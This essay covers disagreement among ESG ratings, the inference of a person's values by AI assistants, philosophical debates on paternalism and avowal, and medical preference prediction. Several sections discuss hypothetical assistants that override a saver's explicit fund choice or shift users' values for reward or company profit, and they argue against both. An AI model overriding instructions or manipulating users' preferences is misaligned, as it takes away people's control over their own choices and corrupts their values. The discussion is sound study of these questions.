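Credit ratings, which assess whether a borrower will repay, agree with each other much more than ESG ratings do. Berg and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.99 between credit ratings. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* comparison in which one agency's credit ratings explained about 82% of the variation in another's (a correlation of about 0.91), while one agency's ESG ratings explained 13% (about 0.36). The numbers depend on the agencies and the year, but the gap is large in both comparisons.

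Berg (2025), in a later article also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, points out that ESG ratings have no single outcome to measure, and he expects raters to keep disagreeing. Credit agencies, by contrast, all try to predict default, and companies have had a century to settle on common standards for financial reports.

### Three reasons for two different scores

Berg and colleagues divide the disagreement into three parts:

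- Scope: the agencies consider different attributes. One includes lobbying and another doesn't.
- Measurement: they consider the same attribute but measure it differently. One judges labor practices by how many workers leave, and another by how many take the company to court.
- Weight: they disagree about how much each attribute should count.

To separate these parts, the researchers collected all 709 indicators behind the six ratings and sorted them into 64 categories by what each was meant to measure. The water category contains 11 indicators, with at least one from every agency. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score, then estimated the weights that best reproduced the agency's overall rating from those scores. The resulting weighted sums explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings, so they describe the agencies' methods well.

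The table applies the method to an invented company and two invented agencies. Scores are in standard deviations from the average company.

| Category | Agency One's score | Agency One's weight | Agency Two's score | Agency Two's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labor practices | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | 1.0 | 0.2 | Not covered | None |
| Taxes | Not covered | None | −0.9 | 0.2 |
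| Overall rating | 0.86 | | −0.14 | |

The ratings differ by exactly 1. To measure the effect of scope, we look only at the categories that only one agency covers. Lobbying adds 0.20 to Agency One's rating and taxes take 0.18 from Agency Two's, a difference of 0.38.

To calculate the measurement part, we give both agencies the same weights in the categories they share. Berg and colleagues estimate these common weights statistically, but here we can use the averages, 0.4 for emissions and 0.4 for labor. The agencies agree about labor, so the whole measurement difference comes from emissions and is 0.4 × (1.2 + 0.2) = 0.56. The remaining 0.06 comes from the different weights.

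In the published averages across all pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The proportions vary widely between pairs. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably use similar data, while measurement accounted for 79% of the disagreement between Moody's and Refinitiv.

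The contributions of measurement, weight and scope also vary between companies. In the 2020 draft's example, Refinitiv rated the mining company Barrick Gold 0.52 standard deviations above average, while KLD rated it 1.10 below. Measurement contributed 0.77 to the gap, weight 0.42 and scope 0.41. The two agencies' different views of executive pay accounted for about a third of the gap.

Whether a disagreement counts as scope or measurement also depends on how researchers sort the indicators. If Berg and colleagues had treated two indicators as comparable only when they were identical, all the disagreement would have counted as scope. When they repeated the analysis with a different set of categories and with data from 2017, measurement still accounted for the largest share of the disagreement. With a different statistical method, scope was as important as measurement. Weight played a minor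 role throughout, and this result matters most for an assistant that knows someone's priorities.

### Disagreement about facts

Some of the measurement problems concern facts that anyone can look up. The agencies' scores for whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board, for example, had a correlation of only 0.59. Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores for lobbying were negatively correlated, so a company that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

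Part of the error is shared across categories, so an agency that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in the others. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, and it explains about 15% of the variation in category scores after accounting for the company and the category. One possible cause is that analysts specialize in companies, so a good general impression of a company affects every score they give it. Another is that some agencies won't give a good score on a question the company left unanswered. Averaging one agency's scores across many categories does not remove this error, because it pushes all the scores in the same direction.

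Most of the corporate carbon emissions figures from Trucost, a widely used data provider, are estimates, even though emissions have a unit and so seem easier to measure than fairness or honesty. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share is about 80% for companies' direct emissions and purchased energy, and about 95% for emissions elsewhere in their supply chains.

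They also describe a case where even exact figures would mislead. A small town in Oregon gets all its electricity from a hydroelectric plant that is already at full capacity. Amazon builds a data center nearby and pays extra to buy the plant's entire output, so the town has to buy electricity from a coal plant instead. Under current accounting practice, Amazon would report no emissions from the data center's electricity, even though the data center caused the coal plant to burn more coal.

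An assistant therefore has to know what the saver means by caring about the climate. Amazon's reported figure may satisfy her if she wants her money kept away from polluters, but it shouldn't if she wants lower emissions. Her donations to a campaign against coal fit both wishes, so they don't show which one she has.

### What the saver's exact weights would settle

If the assistant knew the saver's weights exactly, it could use them instead of the agencies' weights. Suppose she cares only about carbon emissions. In the invented example, that removes the differences in scope and weight, but the agencies' scores for emissions are 1.2 and −0.2. That difference of 1.4 is larger than the difference of 1 between their overall ratings.

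Berg and colleagues' data show a similar pattern: the agencies' scores had an average correlation of 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, compared with 0.53 for the environmental dimension as a whole. Some disagreements cancel out when an agency combines many categories. When the assistant knows that a saver has one clear priority, it has to use the scores for that category, which can be less reliable than the combined score.

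Her weights can still matter, because the 6% measures only how much the six agencies' weights contributed to their disagreement with each other, and her priorities could be far from all of theirs. KLD gave the most weight to how companies manage climate risk, while Moody's gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labor practices. A rating based on the wrong priorities doesn't measure how well a company fits hers. Using her own weights fixes that, but it doesn't show which agency has the facts right.

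The saver's weights also can't fill gaps in the data, because agencies don't collect data on attributes outside their scope. Two of the six had no indicators for climate risk management, so nobody could recover a score for it from their data, whatever weight she gave it. This is a problem for the argument that leaving an attribute out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. On that argument, scope and weight together reflect the agencies' priorities and account for 44% of the disagreement.

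One agency could therefore rank the saver's Fund B high and another rank it low, even if everyone agreed about her values. Some random errors cancel out across a fund's many companies, but an agency's general approach affects its scores for all of them. If the second agency placed Fund B only 0.2 above Fund A, Fund B would be the better choice only if she were willing to give up 3 percentage points of return, rather than 1. If it placed Fund B below Fund A, its scores would not justify buying Fund B, however much she cared about the climate.

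The assistant may not need a rating. If the saver objects to owning oil companies, the assistant can check a list of each fund's holdings. For anything more complicated, Berg and colleagues suggest that investors get the separate indicators from several agencies, apply their own scope and weights, and look into the indicators that still conflict.

Weighted sums, including the assistant's formula, also let a good score on one issue make up for a bad score on another. *The Signal in the Noise* describes a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, an average of 40. The company could treat women worse and LGBTQ+ people slightly better and keep the same average, which most people would find unacceptable. If the saver thinks nothing makes up for expanding a coal mine, no value of λ expresses her view. She needs a rule that excludes such companies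 before the assistant adds up the scores.

### The signal that the ratings share

The ratings disagree, but they are positively correlated, so they seem to have something in common. Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, tried to separate this common element from the errors. They treat each rating as a company's true ESG performance plus noise. If stock returns are related to true performance, using a noisy rating will make the relationship look weaker than it is.

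To correct for this, they replaced each agency's rating with a prediction based on other agencies' ratings. If the agencies' errors are unrelated, the prediction does not carry over the original rating's error. They used seven agencies' ratings of 1,297 companies between 2015 and 2020. The average correlation between agencies was only 0.36. After the correction, the estimated effect of ESG performance on stock returns rose by a median factor of 2.1. Noise made up between 24% and 98.5% of the variation in a rating, depending on the agency.

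This is good evidence that most of the ratings contain a shared signal, but weaker evidence that the signal is what the saver cares about. The researchers say their correction leaves in place other influences, such as the quality of a company's management, so the shared signal may partly reflect how well companies are run. The method also assumes that agencies don't make the same mistakes. A statistical check usually rejected Moody's ratings as a tool for correcting the others, and the researchers think shared errors are the most likely reason.

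They also define true performance using the weights of a representative ESG investor. By that definition, an agency that gives biodiversity unusually high weight is making an error, even though the difference is the useful part of the rating for a client who shares the agency's concern.

Some disagreement is legitimate because agencies have different purposes. Pajuste (2019), in slides discussing *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, compares how the agencies describe their ratings. FTSE Russell wrote that its ratings support alignment with the United Nations' development goals, while MSCI's are meant to measure a company's "resilience to long-term, financially relevant ESG risks." An oil company that is well prepared for carbon taxes might deserve a high resilience score even if it does great damage to the climate. An assistant that mistook this score for a measure of the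 company's effect on the climate would serve the saver badly.

### More disclosure and new rules

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that when a company disclosed more about its ESG conduct, rating agencies disagreed about it more, not less. The result held for the same company over time and for companies that new rules had forced to disclose more. The second test matters because companies that choose to publish more may already be the controversial ones. The explanation is in the title of the American Accounting Association's *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*.

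*The Signal in the Noise* still recommends standardizing what companies disclose while leaving agencies free to interpret it. The two positions are compatible because companies can disclose more without using a common format. If one company reports injuries per worker and another reports injuries per hour, each additional disclosure gives analysts another decision to make. Common definitions would remove that decision but leave room for different opinions about how much injuries matter.

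The European Union regulates the agencies under Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2, 2026. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, supervises them directly, according to its *ESG Rating Providers*. Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources* says that agencies already operating at the start of 2025 had until November 2, 2026 to register for authorization. Linklaters separately reports that other firms can keep publishing an agency's ratings until ESMA decides on its application. Further rules, described in A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities*, require agencies to separate their rating work from their other business.

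According to *ESG Ratings Regulation*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, the regulation aims to make ratings better, more transparent and easier to compare. Clearer descriptions of methods would help an assistant tell a measure of financial risk from a measure of harm. But two agencies could still score the same company's emissions differently, so the largest part of the disagreement could remain even if every agency complied.

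### What a person's investments reveal

An assistant might also use ESG ratings to infer a person's values from their investments. If someone's savings are in companies with high ratings, the assistant could use those holdings to estimate how much the person cares about environmental, social and governance issues. Errors in the ratings would then lead to errors in that estimate.

The same statistics that weakened the link with stock returns apply here. Suppose an observer studies how much more money a group of investors puts into companies with better ESG performance, but can measure that performance only with one agency's rating. With enough data, the estimate will be

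estimated taste = true taste × V/(V + E),

where V is the variance of true performance across companies and E is the variance of the rating's errors. If two agencies' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their ratings is also V/(V + E). A correlation of 0.54 therefore means that the estimated taste for ESG shrinks to 54% of its true size. If investors would put an extra $1,000 into a company for each additional unit of ESG performance, the observer will estimate $540. With the correlation of 0.36 from the later data, the estimate would be $360.

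The estimate shrinks by the same proportion if investors don't know the true performance but rely on a different agency from the observer's. It doesn't shrink if both use the same agency. An observer who knows the correlation can correct the average for a large group by dividing by 0.54, provided the errors are independent. The correction is much less useful for one person with a single fund, because that choice has many other possible explanations.

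An assistant that ignored this error would underestimate how much people care about ESG and would too often recommend the fund with the higher return. It would also see an apparent conflict between people's statements and their investments, when part of the gap came from the ratings.

People also buy these funds for different reasons. In *Why Do Investors Hold Socially Responsible Mutual Funds?*, Riedl and Smeets (2017) linked investors' account data to surveys and to experiments with real money. They found that concern for others and the desire for a good social image both helped explain who held socially responsible funds, while financial motives mattered less. Holders of these funds expected lower returns than from conventional funds and paid higher fees.

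That gives an assistant some reason to treat such a fund as evidence of a value. But an investor who enjoys telling friends about her green fund may not want one that nobody will hear about, and the assistant can't tell whether she would just from seeing the fund in her account.

*Do Investors Care About Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment that raises a problem for the assistant's formula itself. Investors were willing to pay a substantial amount for sustainable investments, but they didn't pay significantly more for investments that did more good. The same was true of people who specialize in investing for social impact. The researchers conclude that this willingness to pay comes mainly from an emotional response rather than a calculation.

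Under the formula, three times the climate benefit is worth three times as much. Suppose the saver once gave up 0.3 percentage points of return for a fund that scored 0.2 higher on the climate scale. The assistant might infer that λ is 1.5 and predict that she would give up 0.9 points for Fund B, which scores 0.6 higher than Fund A. Choosing Fund B means giving up only 0.6 points, so the assistant would buy it. But if she gives up about the same return for any fund that feels sustainable, she would accept a loss of only about 0.3 points and would reject Fund B.

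Heeb and colleagues also found that investors responded to relative impact when they compared several sustainable investments. The saver might therefore pay more for a very green fund if she saw it beside a slightly green one. Her λ would then depend on which funds the assistant showed her, which is another reason not to use one earlier purchase to predict how much she would pay for other green funds.

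In their 2022 slides, Heeb and colleagues warn that this pattern gives fund managers an incentive to design funds that make investors feel good rather than funds with the most impact. They suggest stating impact in monetary terms and using labels that make investors feel best about the funds that do the most good. Either change might make future purchases better evidence of how much people care about impact.

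### Where companies differ from people

Rating a company resembles inferring a person's values, since both reduce incomplete records to a few scores. Agencies that mark a company down for an unanswered question make much the same error as the language model that took a man's silence about national security for indifference. Values inferred from a month of chats correlated at about 0.58 with people's questionnaire answers, which is close to the 0.54 correlation between ESG agencies. We can conclude little from this, because the first figure compares an observer with the person observed, while the second compares two outside observers.

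A company emits a certain amount whether or not anyone measures it, and with enough money investigators could meter every chimney and find out which agency was closer. There may be no such fact about how many percentage points of return the saver would give up for the climate, if Bernheim is right that people often work out such trade-offs only when they have to choose. In that case, more careful observation would show how her answers vary but would not find the exact λ that the formula needs.

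A rating agency that leaves lobbying out of its scope may be serving clients who don't care about it, and an investor who does care can use another agency. But an assistant that leaves the saver's duty to her children out of its list of her values has misdescribed her, because the scope and weights are supposed to be hers.

People are also easier to ask than companies. Agencies send companies questionnaires, but a company has reason to present itself well because it gains from a good rating. The saver has much less reason to mislead her own assistant about her money, although she may still want to sound greener than she is. If the assistant shows her that two agencies disagree about Fund B and explains what each one measures, she can say which measure she had in mind.

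An investor can discover that ESG ratings are unreliable by comparing several agencies, but the saver probably has only one assistant, which gives her only one reading of her values. If that reading is wrong, she may not notice, because she has no other to compare it with.

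## Whether an inferred value has authority over the person

Suppose the saver's assistant has inferred her values correctly. She does care about the climate, and on most days she would give up more than the 0.6 percentage points of return she would lose by choosing Fund B. But she tells the assistant, "I know Fund A holds oil companies. Buy it anyway." Being right about her values doesn't by itself entitle the assistant to buy Fund B. Someone who could predict a neighbor's vote perfectly would still have no right to fill in the neighbor's ballot. Anyone who argues for overriding her has to explain why her values should take priority over her instruction.

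### Wants that people disown

One explanation draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People want things, such as a cigarette, and they also have "second-order" desires about which of their desires should move them. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. In a passage quoted on Pomona College's page about the essay, the addict can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them he acts on.

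A man who tells his assistant to order cigarettes sincerely wants them, but he may wish he didn't. A statement, like a click, can therefore express a desire that the person rejects.

In Frankfurt's account, however, the authority comes from the man's own stand against his craving. An assistant that infers this stand from his nicotine patches and canceled orders has evidence of what he endorses, but gains no authority of its own. The account would support choosing Fund B only if the saver wanted her concern for the climate to govern her savings as well as her donations, and her informed instruction suggests that she doesn't.

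Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are only more desires. A man whose family taught him to be ashamed of loving men may want that love to go away, and it is hard to believe that the shame is more truly his than the love. An assistant that detected both desires would need a further reason to defer to the second-order one.

### What a better-informed self would want

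Other philosophers tie a person's good to what they would want if they knew more, so neither what the person says nor what they do settles it. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), appeals to the desires people would have if they appreciated the true nature of what they desire. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asks what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and clear fluids would help him more than milk, which is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, so they are good for him even though he doesn't ask or reach for them.

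Railton's wording also avoids the problem in Thoma's example of the man who knows too much to want a book, because the man could still want his less informed self to read one.

AI researchers have taken up the idea. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) treats ideal preferences as a possible target for AI systems, distinct from instructions, revealed preferences, interests and values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that would infer what people would want if they had better information or thought harder. It treats this as only a partial solution, because people's preferences also change in ways unrelated to information.

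David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single fully informed self exists to consult. To compare possible lives, that self would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences exclude others. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish is never having known the alternatives, so nobody can fully grasp that life while remembering life in a city. Someone who lived each life in turn, with amnesia in between, would still have to compare them from some standpoint. Sobel also noted that a vastly better-informed self might regard our condition roughly as we regard severe brain damage, and might prefer that we were dead. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that taking in so much information would change a person's character. The informed self would be close to a stranger, and it isn't clear why a stranger's wishes should bind anyone.

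These objections are strong against appeals to perfect information but weak against correcting a single mistake. Lonnie needs one fact about milk, and learning it wouldn't turn him into someone else. The saver already knows the corresponding fact about Fund A. To argue for Fund B, the assistant would have to imagine her with further knowledge, such as a vivid sense of what floods do to people. But a vivid sense of poverty in old age might make her prefer Fund A, and so might evidence that her choice of fund hardly affects emissions. The answer would depend partly on which knowledge the assistant chose to give her. The assistant would then be open to much the same criticism as economists who posit a rational agent inside each person.

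### Sovereignty over one's own choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will promote their welfare, interests, values or good. If the assistant buys Fund B because it believes it knows the saver's values, the purchase meets all three conditions, since she granted the power it uses but has refused this purpose.

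Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates two objections to such acts. The first is that allowing them tends to do more harm than good in the long run. This objection is weaker in the saver's case if the inference is accurate, but a general policy of overriding people would also apply when the inference is wrong. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whatever its consequences. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compared this personal sovereignty to that of a nation, which a foreign army would violate even if it crossed the border only to repair the roads.

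Sovereignty in this sense leaves room for checking that a choice is voluntary. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because nobody there speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes keep him off the bridge even if he knew. Feinberg defended soft paternalism and required stronger evidence that a choice was voluntary when the harm was greater or harder to reverse. The saver can sell Fund A whenever she likes, so it would be enough to ask her once whether she knows what it holds, and she has already answered.

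An assistant can practice hard paternalism without appearing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects only people's choice of means, from strong paternalism, which corrects their ends. A weak paternalist may make a driver wear a seatbelt if the driver really prefers safety to convenience. Weak paternalism therefore depends on knowing what a person really prefers, which is what a value inference is meant to identify. If the assistant overrules the saver's choice of Fund A because it has concluded that she really wants to protect the climate, that is strong paternalism, though it looks like a modest correction of her means. She has other ends too, and the disagreement is over how much return she is willing to give up for the climate.

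Arneson argues in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg gave the best available arguments against hard paternalism and that they fail. If it isn't wrong to put a person's good ahead of her right to choose, Arneson would return to a broadly utilitarian liberalism like Mill's. Even then, overriding the saver's choice would have to do her some good. Fund B costs her about $120 in the first year, and most of any benefit to the climate would go to other people. Caring for nature is one of her values, but serving it isn't the same as making her better off. A hard paternalist therefore has a much stronger case for keeping the man off the bridge than for buying Fund B.

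All these arguments concern adults who can understand and state a choice, which some patients can't.

### A statement as a commitment

So far, the saver's instruction has counted either as evidence about her or as the exercise of a right. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) suggests that it can also be part of what makes a value hers. Moran argues that people don't usually learn their own attitudes by observing themselves. A woman who wonders whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky, not at her past behavior. Likewise, if someone asks whether she values honesty, she considers whether honesty is worth caring about, and in answering she partly makes up her mind. Moran calls such an answer an avowal. He contrasts this with the case of a patient who accepts her analyst's evidence that she is angry with a dead parent but can't avow the anger. She knows about her anger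 much as she might know about someone else's.

If this is right, a sincere statement does something a prediction can't. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler's record suggests that he will relapse. But if he treats his resolution as just more evidence about what he will do, he is no longer resolved.

Avowal matters most in what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, where each option has its own value and neither is better overall. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes these as choices in which the person can make one option worth choosing by committing to it. If the saver's choice between return and climate is hard in this sense, there is no exact λ for the assistant to discover, and her instruction settles the matter.

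Lang proposes AI advisers that keep one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, and that give advice meant to narrow the gap. Matthieu Queloz criticizes the proposal in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025). In his example, an adviser with superhuman recall lists 132 earlier occasions on which the user felt differently and concludes that "your present disavowal is an outlier." The adviser might be wrong, but the user may find its conclusion hard to resist. Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist, and would be just as hard to resist if it came from a diary or from 30 close friends and relatives.

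Lang is right about what the user has valued until now. But the 132 occasions can't show that the user hasn't just changed their mind, because the first choice after any change looks like an exception to the earlier pattern. The model may also have made the same mistake in interpreting all 132 records, which is less likely with thirty friends because each observes the person separately.

### Self-deception, hypocrisy and trying to change

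People can deceive themselves about their values, so avowing a value isn't enough to make it one's own. A lawyer may sincerely say that he no longer cares about status and still check every night which of his rivals has been promoted. His avowal commits him to something he isn't living by. Inference can help people notice such gaps. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose using it for self-knowledge, and suggest that a language model trained on a person's own data could infer their shifting values and make them explicit. A model that showed the lawyer his pattern would give him a chance to change his mind or his habits, but if it accepted a grander job title on his behalf, it would be acting on a motive he has rejected.

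Hypocrisy is a different problem, because the hypocrite doesn't mean what he says. An executive who praises green travel in speeches but books private jets hasn't committed himself to protecting the climate, although others may fairly hold him to his words. His bookings are better evidence of his values than his speeches. But this gives his assistant no reason to override him, because what he tells it in private matches what he does.

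The commitment view works best for people who are trying to change. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music, which doesn't yet move her. From her listening history, an assistant would conclude that she doesn't value classical music, which is largely true for now. But her stated wish to love it is the start of an effort to acquire that value, and an assistant that canceled the class as a poor match would cut the effort short.

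Lang's own test case is a lapsed vegetarian who tells his AI adviser that he doesn't identify with the vegetarian ideal it attributes to him. Lang gives three possible explanations:

- The adviser's model of him was wrong.
- The model was right, but he has changed.
- He still holds the value and denies it, from weakness of will or because he doesn't know himself well.

"I never cared about that" points to the first explanation and "I no longer care" to the second, but someone in the third situation might say either. Lang proposes that the adviser favor by default the values a user endorses after deliberation, and ask for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. That standard is sensible for revising a model of the user, but it asks too much as a condition for carrying out an instruction, because the man shouldn't have to justify his choice of a burger to his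 software.

### A smoker and a churchgoer

Inference can support what a person says or undermine it. The table compares two invented men.

| | Smoker | Churchgoer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual behavior | Buys a pack a day | Attends every Sunday and gives monthly |
| What he says | He wants to quit | In public, he recites the creed |
| Private traces | Nicotine patches, canceled orders, a call to a clinic | Late-night reading about losing faith, a prayer app he no longer opens |
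| Likely truth | He does want to quit | He has stopped believing |

An assistant that relied on each man's most frequent behavior would get both wrong, offering the smoker cigarettes and the churchgoer daily devotions. If it also considered the private traces, it would find that the smoker's words are a better guide to his values than his purchases, but the churchgoer's public words are no better a guide than his attendance.

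Even if the assistant correctly infers that the churchgoer has lost his faith, it still knows little about how to treat him. If he asks it to book a parish retreat, his loss of faith is no reason to refuse. He may be going for his wife or the choir, or he may hope to regain his belief, which would make him similar to Callard's music student. Mentioning his doubts on a shared family calendar could seriously harm him. The smoker has told the assistant of his lasting wish to quit, but tonight he asks it for a pack. Frankfurt's account favors the wish to quit because the man endorses it, whether or not the assistant has inferred anything.

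A person's considered principles can also be worse than their conduct. Lang cites Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. An assistant that acted on Huck's stated values would have turned Jim in.

### Values shaped by circumstance

What people say and do can agree and still be a poor guide to what they would want in better circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined people who, like the fox in the fable, stop wanting what they can't have. He calls the resulting preferences adaptive if the change happens without their awareness, and distinguishes them from preferences people have deliberately trained in themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who worried about people adapting to oppression. A woman whose family never let her handle money may say she is happy to leave it to her husband, and may never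 look at an account. An assistant could infer her preference correctly and still not know what she would want if she had a real choice.

An injured runner who comes to love swimming may be better off for it, so not all adaptation is suspect. But Elster's argument weakens the authority of inferred values at least as much as that of stated ones, because the same circumstances shape both.

### When the assistant changes what people want

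An assistant can also change a person's values. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she is truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

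In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, an assistant can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now rates being shown them at −100 each time, but he rates it at +100 once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist. They note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose another man dreads running and rates his first run at −100, but loves running from then on and rates every later run at +100. Assume that in both stories doing nothing scores 0 and each man returns to his old view if the assistant stops pushing. The table applies Carroll and colleagues' eight candidate rules to ten days of pushing.

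| Rule for judging what the assistant does | Score for pushing every day | Result in both stories |
|---|---|---|
| Use his view on each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 | Pushes |
| Use his final view | +1,000 | Pushes |
| Use his initial view | −1,000 | Does nothing |
| Use the view he would have had without the assistant | −1,000 | Does nothing |
| Use his view on each day, but never change how his views develop | Not allowed | Does nothing |
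| Consider only today's rating | −100 on the first day | Does nothing |
| Act only if no version of him would be worse off than if the assistant did nothing | −1,000 for his original self | Does nothing |
| Use the view that someone has picked as the correct one | +1,000 or −1,000 | Depends on the pick |

The first two rules reward the assistant for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The next five protect Bob but keep the other man from discovering that he loves running. The last rule can get both cases right, but only if someone has already decided which version of each man to trust, and the numbers provide no basis for that decision.

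The rules that lead to restraint here can cause harm in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that used his initial view would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life. An assistant that considered only today's rating would favor clickbait, which pleases people briefly and then disillusions them.

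Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model's reward functions can't directly represent a preference about the change itself. Frankfurt's second-order desires would help here. The reluctant runner may wish that he liked running, whereas Bob doesn't wish to believe in conspiracies, and an assistant could tell the two cases apart by asking them beforehand. Asking afterward works less well, because by then Bob may be glad that he changed.

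*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one form of this problem "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. Suppose the company that makes the saver's assistant earns more from Fund B, and the assistant shows her climate news every morning for a year. Her concern about the climate may then be real and the inference accurate, but that concern would be a poor reason to overrule her, because the assistant helped produce it for the company's benefit.

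Deciding which influences are acceptable is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest arguments so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two in practice. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose regulating the influence itself, so that people's values develop in ways they endorse on reflection and manipulation stays within limits. They also point out that asking people what they want can change what they want, so an assistant can't eliminate its influence by asking questions. Reflective endorsement isn't a complete safeguard either, because a persuasive assistant may influence the reflection too.

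### From the person's preferences to the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can't be the final target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct preferences from values and reasons, and when these change, the new preferences may be neither better nor worse informed than the old ones. The researchers propose that designers aim for the ideal of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what a person values. It would help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and let the person's values change without manipulating them.

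Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also write that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests. The ideal therefore does not settle the saver's case. Respect for her autonomy favors Fund A, while giving priority to her values could favor Fund B if "values" means only her concern for the climate. The researchers leave the exact standards for society to decide.

Later work has mostly built on their argument. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a deployed model serves a fixed snapshot of people's preferences while its user keeps changing. Li reports a proposal by Edelman and colleagues (2025) to align AI with "thick" values, which include a justification, because values without one may come from addiction, manipulation or unequal power. *Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further toward overriding people. It holds that the standards of a role may sometimes outweigh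 preferences, to better support people's wants, relationships and institutions.

Standards for the role would tell an assistant what to do when a person's preferences conflict, but they would also give power to whoever writes them. A company could decide that a good assistant favors sustainable funds, or its own funds. Queloz therefore wants protection from domination to come first and the norms behind such systems to be open to public challenge. Lang accepts the first demand and supports the second, but has reservations about how much democratic control it would involve. The stockbroker's existing role also offers a guide. A stockbroker can warn a client about a fund, or decline to place the order, but can't use her money to buy a fund she has refused.

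## When the person cannot speak: predicting patients' wishes

A doctor often has to act before a patient can give instructions, whereas a stockbroker can usually wait for a client's. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered a severe brain injury when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. Somebody has to decide for her, and she left no instructions that an inference about her values could override.

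Such decisions are common. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked the capacity to decide when a key medical decision arose. A surrogate, usually a relative, then decides for them. Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of guidance:

1. The patient's own choice now, if she can make one.
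2. What she said earlier, ideally in an advance directive, a document with instructions for a time when she can't decide.
3. What she would probably choose, judging by her values, past decisions and remarks.
4. What would benefit her most, if nobody knows her values.

Substituted judgment means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into the factual question of what the patient would have decided if she could and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Better predictions can help only with the factual question.

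### How well relatives predict

In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of surrogates' accuracy. In these studies, patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, surrogates were correct about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the margin of error as 63% to 72%, and reports accuracy of 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% for dementia.

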